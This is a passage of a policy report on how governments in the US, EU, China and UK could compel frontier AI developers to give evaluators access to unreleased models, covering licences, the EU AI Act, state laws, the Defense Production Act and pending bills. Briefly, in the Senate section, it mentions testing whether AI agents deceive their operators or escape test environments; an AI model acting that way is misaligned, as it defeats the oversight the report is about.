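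### A right of access or only pressure

The June letter restricted who could use the models but did not entitle CAISI to test them. CAISI already had its own agreement with Anthropic, and any new access came from promises Anthropic made while trying to make its products available again.

Those promises are more generous than the ones in most memoranda. For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic said it would give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It also offered significant computing power and staff to work alongside the evaluators. But it did not promise a minimum number of days or say who decides whether a model qualifies.

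Lutnick's letter of 30 June records a vaguer commitment to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his warning that the department could reimpose the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the precise commitments are secret, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

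The result is almost the reverse of a typical MoU on the five questions about enforceability. Commerce can impose a severe sanction within hours, even before a launch, but Anthropic has no clear duty to meet. The company cannot know how many days of testing would satisfy Commerce, and no written term entitles CAISI to the next model. If Anthropic offered four days, Commerce could treat that as a breach or ignore it, depending on officials' attitude to the company at the time.

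Kessler was fairly open about using the threat. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they stayed out of the voluntary process. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also treats the directive as a reminder that the government can require what companies now offer voluntarily. It contrasts this with the EU, whose power to evaluate models rests on a published law.

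So the episode put pressure on developers to grant access but gave the government no right to it. An American evaluator may get more from that pressure than from a memorandum. One weakness is that an export licence covers only foreign users. Anthropic lost its American customers as well because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones. A developer that could verify its users' nationality would be able to launch an untested model in the United States without this licence.

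Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people use is also a drastic response to a cancelled test, so the threat may not be believable for small breaches. Rasser (2026) makes a related complaint in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses emergency controls and closed-door pressure because it has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies.

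The American licence requirement was a new obstacle for AISI because the letter covered any foreign person anywhere. That would include British evaluators, so AISI would have needed Lutnick's permission to test either model during those weeks. If the US government writes permanent export rules for frontier models, the British government should ask for an exemption for allied evaluators.

The department could turn some of this pressure into a right of access. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control that identifies the models of concern by technical thresholds, under the holding category that export rules reserve for newly controlled items. Licences under that control could carry an access condition, such as 30 days of CAISI testing on each new model before any foreign customer uses it. Developers and CAISI would both know what access was required. The department would be much safer relying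 on a new law from Congress than on its current reading of "export" to cover customers who use a model remotely.

### Registration in China

China's system is much closer to a general licence. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement broadly to public chatbots. The step is legally a filing, but in practice a company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to launch. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

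The assessment mostly tests what the model says. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When it puts a sample of at least 1,000 to the model, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

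Officials also test the models. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local CAC offices were reviewing training data and sending models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one developer told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process had taken months. Developers accept this because they cannot lawfully serve the Chinese public otherwise.

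An evaluator like AISI would learn little about dangerous abilities from this kind of testing. Checking whether a chatbot gives approved answers means testing it with its filters on, but AISI often needs them off. A model could give approved answers to every question about Chinese politics and still be able to break into a power company's network. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model internally without offering it to the public.

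China's system shows that hundreds of companies will submit to testing when access to a large market depends on it. It has not had that effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their services in mainland China. A smaller country that copied the system would have to consider how many developers would stay out of its market.

### Leases of federal land

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which set out a plan to lease Defense and Energy Department land for very large AI data centres. A developer short of electricity and building sites might accept substantial conditions to get both. According to the White House, the order required developers on these sites to meet security standards and to evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there.

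A duty to evaluate a model does not necessarily give the government access to it. Unless the lease names CAISI or another agency as the tester, a developer may be able to run its own tests and submit a report. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any developer had signed a lease under it, so the condition was never applied. His replacement order still offers federal land for data centres, but it covers permits and construction, not model testing.

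A future lease could include a proper access clause. This would give the government longer-lasting leverage than a single approval such as a merger clearance, because the developer needs the land for as long as the data centre runs. The clause would have to cover every frontier model the developer trains anywhere. Otherwise the developer could train its most sensitive model in a data centre on private land and use the federal site for everything else.

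Eviction would be too severe a penalty for one missed test. The developer might have billions of dollars of equipment on the site, and the department that leased the land would probably want it to stay. The lease could instead forbid the developer to use the site to run a new model for customers until CAISI had tested the model. A developer with spare computing power elsewhere could run the model there, but this would be much harder for one that had leased federal land because it was short of capacity.

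## Statutory powers already in force

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers to give government testers access to frontier models, and to fine those that refuse. This power clearly covers models on sale in the EU. It is unclear whether it covers models before launch, though the wording of the EU AI Act suggests that it does not cover wholly new ones. In the United States, state laws on frontier models require developers to provide documents and incident reports, and the federal Defense Production Act of 1950 might allow the government to demand more.

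### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on developers of those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers can know this before training ends, because they plan their computing in advance. The EU AI Office should therefore hear about a new frontier model well before its launch.

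| Article | What the Commission can do | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Nothing, though the AI Office may start with a dialogue |
| 92 | Demand access to the model and evaluate it | Consultation with the AI Board, which represents member states, and one of two triggers |
| 93 | Require compliance or safety fixes; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safety fixes, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
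| 101 | Fine the developer | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate a model's systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. "In particular" suggests that the AI Office can act without an alert, so for a frontier model it can probably skip the request for documents and ask for access at once.

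According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, refusing access is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The Act sets the same maximum fine for every offence listed in the article, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for refusing access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

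That may still be too little for some developers. Deterring the developer in the earlier licensing example would take a fine of more than $400 million, and 3% of turnover exceeds that only when annual sales are above about $13 billion. The Act also uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the ceiling lags behind a fast-growing company's sales. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which are usually charged for each day of delay, but it sets no rate for them. A longer refusal can increase the fine, but it is not clear that the developer would also owe a daily charge.

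The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the resulting changes and shows none in Articles 92, 93 or 101. An older transitional rule still gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the Commission's guidance for developers.

### How deep the access goes and who does the testing

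*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and took effect on 10 August. The European Commission can demand access to a model through a programming interface, as well as to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure. It can ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which is close to the rule Apollo Research proposed for outside evaluators.

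The regulation addresses several ways a developer could undermine a test. Access must be free of technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, which should rule out very low query caps. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that would record the testers' questions. It sets the deadline for access in each decision, and the developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Neither the Act nor the regulation guarantees a minimum number of testing days, so the time available for testing depends largely on how the AI Office drafts each decision.

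AI Office staff can do the testing, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, take them directly from the scientific panel or hire them under EU purchasing rules. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible but awkward in practice, because outside testers mostly learn to evaluate unreleased models by working with the companies that make them. Such contracts do not automatically exclude a tester, but a developer can object to an appointment on grounds of independence.

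### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has so far used its power to request information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that it sent the first requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU.

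In August, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct a compliance evaluation when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Poor answers to a formal request would meet that condition, but volunteered documents do not. The August requests may therefore have been a necessary step towards a compliance evaluation, whatever else they were for.

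In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urging the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. By then there was no public sign that the AI Office had evaluated any model under Article 92.

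The slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission's spokesman said more bluntly in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

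Staffing is the other constraint. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office also needs to find out when something has gone wrong. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain. According to the paper, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, possibly in part because of this uncertainty.

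### Whether the power reaches an unreleased model

Article 92 allows an evaluation of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not mention the market. Any limit has to come from the articles that define what the Act covers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, collects most of the relevant wording, and four passages favour a narrow reading:

- Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union".
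- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".
- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that developers' duties "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

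On this reading, a new model comes under the AI Office's authority on the day it launches. Before then, it is not legally a "general-purpose AI model", so Article 92 does not apply to it. The European Commission's public guidance, *Scope and objectives*, lists research and development before release among the Act's exemptions.

The broad reading starts from duties that make sense only before launch. A developer may have to notify the Commission of a model while still training it. That duty would have nothing to apply to if no unreleased model counted as a general-purpose model, so the exclusion in Article 3(63) cannot be as wide as it looks. The preamble also says developers should manage systemic risk "along the entire model's lifecycle", which the Commission's guidelines define as starting with the large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training. In another document, the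 Commission accepts that some duties relate to the development stage, according to Lexis+, a legal research service. A supervisor that cannot see the model until launch would struggle to check whether the developer had met those duties.

Supporters of the broad reading can also cite the implementing regulation, which allows urgent measures "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This power would be odd if the Commission had no authority before launch. But the phrase could also mean stopping further supply of a model already on the market, and a regulation that sets procedures under the Act cannot widen the Act.

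The narrow reading seems somewhat stronger for a wholly new model, because Parliament and member states could have given the AI Office early access when they required early notification, but did not. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, Stan's report that the Commission can evaluate models before release is reliable only for some models.

The Commission's definition of "model" may offer the best route to an unreleased model. Under the guidelines, everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run is the same model, whether the work happens before or after launch. If a developer launches a model in Europe in March, trains it further over the summer and plans to sell the result under a new name in September, the Commission would treat the September version as the March model. Because that model is already on the market, the AI Office could demand access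 to the new version in August. A successor with its own pre-training run would be a different model. The AI Office can ask the developer which kind of launch is coming, which outsiders often cannot tell.

The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it "for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service" to others. Pistillo, who works for Apollo Research, goes further, arguing that a developer puts a system into service when it builds an unreleased model into that system for its own staff in the EU, and that recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but he thinks this does not cover a model that a company uses to develop its next product. He accepts that the question is open and that testing before any deployment probably falls outside the Act. His argument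 also requires some link with the EU, such as staff in Dublin or Paris, which a developer could remove by keeping the model in California.

| Situation of the model | Can the AI Office demand access? |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Yes |
| Unreleased update, built on the same pre-training run as a model on sale in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's view |
| Unreleased, but essential to a service the developer provides in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's view |
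| Unreleased, used by the developer's staff in the EU for product research | Arguable |
| New pre-training run, still in testing | Probably not |
| Released only to partners outside the EU | Probably not, unless a product built on it reaches the EU |

The last row has already mattered. Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to selected partners, and Stan reports that the EU sought access to Mythos for months before reaching an agreement in June. The enforcement powers had not yet begun, but they might not have helped even if they had. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations in September, and the model could have threatened European computer networks without being on the European market.

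### Acting before a launch date

Even where Article 92 applies, a fine comes too late to secure testing before release. Suppose the developer that plans to launch on 1 March is updating a model it already sells in the EU. The AI Office orders access by 20 February, and the developer refuses. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, so it cannot impose a fine before mid-March.

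Interim measures are faster, as the Commission can use them to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there appears to be an infringement and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A refusal to give access meets the first condition. The risk is harder to show without the model, but the AI Office could rely on tests of the previous version or on findings from CAISI or AISI.

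The European Commission might also be able to restrict or withdraw a model if its developer refuses a test. The Commission's *Article 93* page requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand safety fixes, but not before it restricts or withdraws a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that the refusal makes a restriction necessary. The developer would probably reply that a ban is out of proportion to a missed test, and the Commission has not yet had to defend such a restriction in court.

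### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's code of practice gives the AI Office more information before a launch, but no access to the model itself. Signatories promise to write a safety report on each model before putting it on the market. Pistillo notes that the report must describe how the developer has used the model so far, including to build or test other models. The AI Office could use these reports to decide which models to evaluate and to identify internal use that might bring a model within the AI Act. Signatories also promise to continue developing and using a model only while they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

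Companies have some reason to sign the code. Christoph explains that companies that haven't signed, of which Meta was the most prominent in May, can expect more requests and more detailed ones. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

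SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act on internal use. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the emergency office. California may therefore learn about an unreleased model that the AI Office has no clear right to test. But SB 53 does not let the emergency office or the attorney general demand access to the model to check the company's summary. The attorney general might obtain some access through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need to suspect a violation, and the company could release the model long before a lawsuit ended.

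New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than SB 53's, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has long examined banks, but the act does not give it a similar right to test models.

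| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What officials receive | Frameworks, launch reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Frameworks, launch reports, incident reports |
| Can they demand the model? | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

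*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists Illinois and New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. If the Illinois law closely copies SB 53, it would also give state officials documents and incident reports. Anyone relying on it for access to a model would need to check whether it names an official who may demand the model.

Carnegie's title describes the approach behind SB 53, in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Carnegie presents the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules, and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. That seems right, because an official who receives a report that a model cannot help build a weapon can check the report's reasoning, but not whether the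 model would pass a test the developer did not run.

The penalties are also small. A developer with $13 billion in sales risks about $390 million under the EU Act and $1 million for a violation in California. A company may still comply to protect its reputation, or because it would have written most of the documents anyway. Neither would be a strong reason to comply if a future amendment required access to the model itself, so a state that added a right of access would also need to raise the penalty.

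### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Hegseth threatened to use the Act for a different purpose, to make Anthropic supply Claude. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, such as shipbuilding and semiconductors.

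President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their own safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

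The revocation left the statute unchanged, so a president could issue a similar order without asking Congress. Much of the Defense Production Act is temporary, though, and Congress has to keep renewing it. A 2018 extension ran to 30 September 2025. The power in section 705 lasts while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so it would continue until September 2027 even without a later renewal. An agency should still check the latest extension before relying on section 705, because a court may ask what purpose an inquiry serves if the rest of the act has lapsed.

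Whether "information" includes a working model is much less certain. Weights are stored in files, which a subpoena can reach. But evaluators want to run the model for weeks, which produces new information, and a power to obtain information from a company does not obviously include using its product to create more. Other sections of the act cover obtaining goods and services, which suggests that Congress did not intend section 705 to cover them.

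"Property" is probably the better word for the government to rely on. A model on a company's server is property in the ordinary sense, and officials could inspect it there without taking a copy. Running the model is arguably part of inspecting it, since a factory inspector can reasonably ask to see a machine switched on. The developer would answer that "property" comes at the end of a list of records and premises, and that spending thirty days trying to make a model write attack code is an experiment rather than an inspection. No court appears to have decided the point, and judges may hesitate to find such a large new power in a law from 1950.

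The inquiry must also be "necessary or appropriate" to carrying out the Defense Production Act. Testing whether a model could disable weapons factories would fit that purpose. The president must have rules requiring officials to define an inquiry's scope first and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. The government therefore has little basis for using section 705 while CAISI gets what it needs by agreement, but a stronger one when a developer withdraws.

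A safer use would be to demand reports, as Biden's order did. The Commerce Department could ask a developer to disclose every dangerous-capability test it has run on an unreleased model, with the transcripts. It could perhaps also require the developer to run tests designed by CAISI and report the scores, although the company would again have to create information. CAISI would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly, and could not give it questions that depend on classified knowledge unless the developer's staff who handled them had security clearances.

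If a company ignored a subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the company would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed. The statute's own penalty for a wilful refusal is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but its executives would take the possibility of prison seriously. The company could also plausibly argue that the law does not cover models, and a judge would probably need more than two weeks to decide.

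## Proposed laws that would compel access

A new law could give government evaluators a clear right to run unreleased models, which the Defense Production Act leaves uncertain. Of the main proposals in the US Congress, only the oldest clearly does this. The others rely on private auditors, let officials block a model, or leave the details for later. Britain is still debating whether to legislate, because ministers fear that a law would lead developers to keep their models out of the country.

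### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and already employ people with the clearances for the most sensitive tests. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and give the department any material it requested, including code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a covered model without complying would be breaking the law and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

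On paper, this is the strongest right of access in any American proposal, because it creates a duty, names the agency that can demand compliance, and applies before launch. But the bill sets no minimum testing period, so a developer could supply everything the department requested, declare that it had complied, and launch while the testers were still working.

The minimum fine is also low. In the earlier licensing example, launching two weeks early was worth $200 million to the developer, while the minimum fine for those two weeks would be $14 million. A court could impose more, and a developer that openly broke a federal ban would face problems besides the fine, but Congress could easily raise the minimum.

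### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a system in which a new under secretary of commerce would license private independent verification organisations (IVOs). The largest developers would have to hire one to assess continuously whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. The IVO could see unredacted records and assessments "at any time", and a developer that broke these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

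The summary lists no matching right for CAISI or any other government evaluator. It also doesn't list the model among the things an IVO can see. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires licence applicants to propose benchmarks, which would be hard to run without the model. Commerce could probably settle the question of model access in its licensing rules, but addressing it in the bill would be safer.

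Private verifiers can hire faster and pay better than a government, and a developer may be more comfortable with a private firm than with an intelligence agency. But private verifiers would not normally have the classified knowledge that some biological and cyber tests need. The developer also hires them, so the bill tries to protect their independence through conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report on the market by Congress's auditors. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

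There may be too few qualified organisations to do the work at first. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that government must supply independent assurance until a private market develops, and must keep the authority to act after that. This seems right for pre-release testing, since CAISI already has the staff and the test environments. The simplest fix to the FRONTIER Act would be to give CAISI the same "at any time" access as the verifiers, and to name the model explicitly as something that access covers.

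The duty to hire an IVO could also miss some developers of powerful models. It applies only to developers that, over 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and used it only internally might have almost no revenue, and so would be exempt. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

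The bill's emergency powers are much stronger than its access rules. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, longer than any period of access American evaluators are known to have had. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

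However, a cancelled test would not by itself justify an order. The secretary needs at least a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. Without access to the model, the secretary would have to get the evidence from the developer or from an IVO, which must report such a risk within 72 hours. Once an order was in force, the secretary could perhaps make a CAISI test one of the conditions for lifting it.

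The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the export directive against Anthropic, and it would give developers the hearing and appeal that Lutnick's letters lacked. The Commerce Department could still argue that it was acting for another reason, such as diversion to a foreign military.

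The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification or incident reporting. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An earlier draft would have limited the override of state law to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and safety groups opposed even that. The July bill preserves states' purchasing rules, so California could still ask for model access in its contracts.

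The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill was still pending there in September (LegiScan, 2026).

A separate House bill from the same week covers only emergencies. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes how it would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, but the bill would not give evaluators a way to examine them.

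### The Senate negotiations

Three senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The draft would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Developers could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

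The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges". They had published no text by mid-September. The choice matters because an official who blocks a model without having tested it will have to defend the decision in court using evidence from the developer or a private auditor.

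Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, under her principles, NIST would set safety standards, and government and third-party testers would examine models continuously. A committee aide suggested dividing the testing by expertise. Government would test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, and outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

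That division makes sense as a way to share scarce staff, but writing it into law would be a mistake. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 dealt with the kind of misbehaviour that the aide would leave to others. Cantwell's principles leave penalties for later, though the aide mentioned civil and criminal ones. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law and have it write voluntary testing standards, so her position has moved somewhat towards compulsion.

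| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Department of Energy | Licensed private verifiers | In dispute | Government and third-party testers |
| Before which event? | Deployment | No fixed event; access is continuous | Release, for the power to block | No fixed event; testing is continuous |
| How deep? | Code, training data and weights on request | Unredacted records and assessments | No published text | No detail yet |
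| Sanction | Unlawful to deploy; at least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Blocked release | Undecided |
| Lead agency | Energy | Commerce | In dispute | NIST, for standards |
| State laws | Not overridden | Partly overridden | Overridden | No position reported |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after the November elections, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and take it back through committee.

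### What British ministers could do about a dangerous model

In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI thought might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan named no power to stop the release. He pointed to laws for particular sectors. The Procurement Act 2023, for example, lets the government keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and other legislation protects against dangerous chemicals and pathogens, but none of these laws would keep the model from the public. He also cited AISI's voluntary work with developers.

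Around the start of 2025, the UK government agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation, and promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that it also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, although the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary role. In March, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that ministers still had an ambition to legislate. By July the emphasis had changed. Asked about statutory powers for AISI, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

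Relying on sector regulators works for a hospital's diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator can inspect where doctors use it, but not for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the most dangerous user will not be working in a regulated sector.

Ministers became less definite during 2026. On 8 July Narayan told Liam Byrne's committee that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also noted that AISI was already getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI having tested it. That month ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting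 under cyber bill*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest the government has come to a power of access. Smith reads it broadly, as letting ministers test companies' systems, require companies to run their own tests, and punish those that refuse. A foreign developer could fall under the bill indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith opposes the clause and may be giving it the widest possible meaning.

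Even under the wide reading, the power would not fully cover models before release. A developer becomes a critical supplier because important customers already use its model, so the power would apply much more readily to a model in use than to a wholly new one. Ministers might be able to apply it to a successor model if the same customers planned to adopt it. The details are still undecided, and Telecompaper reports that the government will consult industry on them.

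A backbench amendment to the same bill, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would have given ministers "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models. These powers would have been easier to enforce, because a UK data centre cannot move abroad. But *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) defines an emergency as requiring a security or operational compromise of a network, which would come too late for pre-release testing.

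### The case for a British power

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called in July for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical ability but thought its findings were disconnected from regulatory action. Its proposal would combine a right to test with a power to act on the results, which the American bills mostly separate.

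In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also asked for a new oversight body. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wanted the body to have "teeth" and to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, bases his case more directly on AISI's position. The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable, and points out that cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It also treats access, independent verification and safety evidence before release as three separate gaps, so a right to test would close only the first.

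Byrne later questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help build their successors, in an exchange on 30 November (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham read out a letter in which AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. If AISI is right, a power that begins shortly before public release will miss a growing part of the risk, because the model may already have helped to train the next one.

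On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, told the Doha Forum that "released models cannot be recalled". In the speech, she asked for testing before release to become the norm (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She also warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" (Associated Press, 2026, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*). Supporters of a statute can use her argument about timing, but a norm can be voluntary, and she seems to have addressed her request to the companies rather than Parliament.

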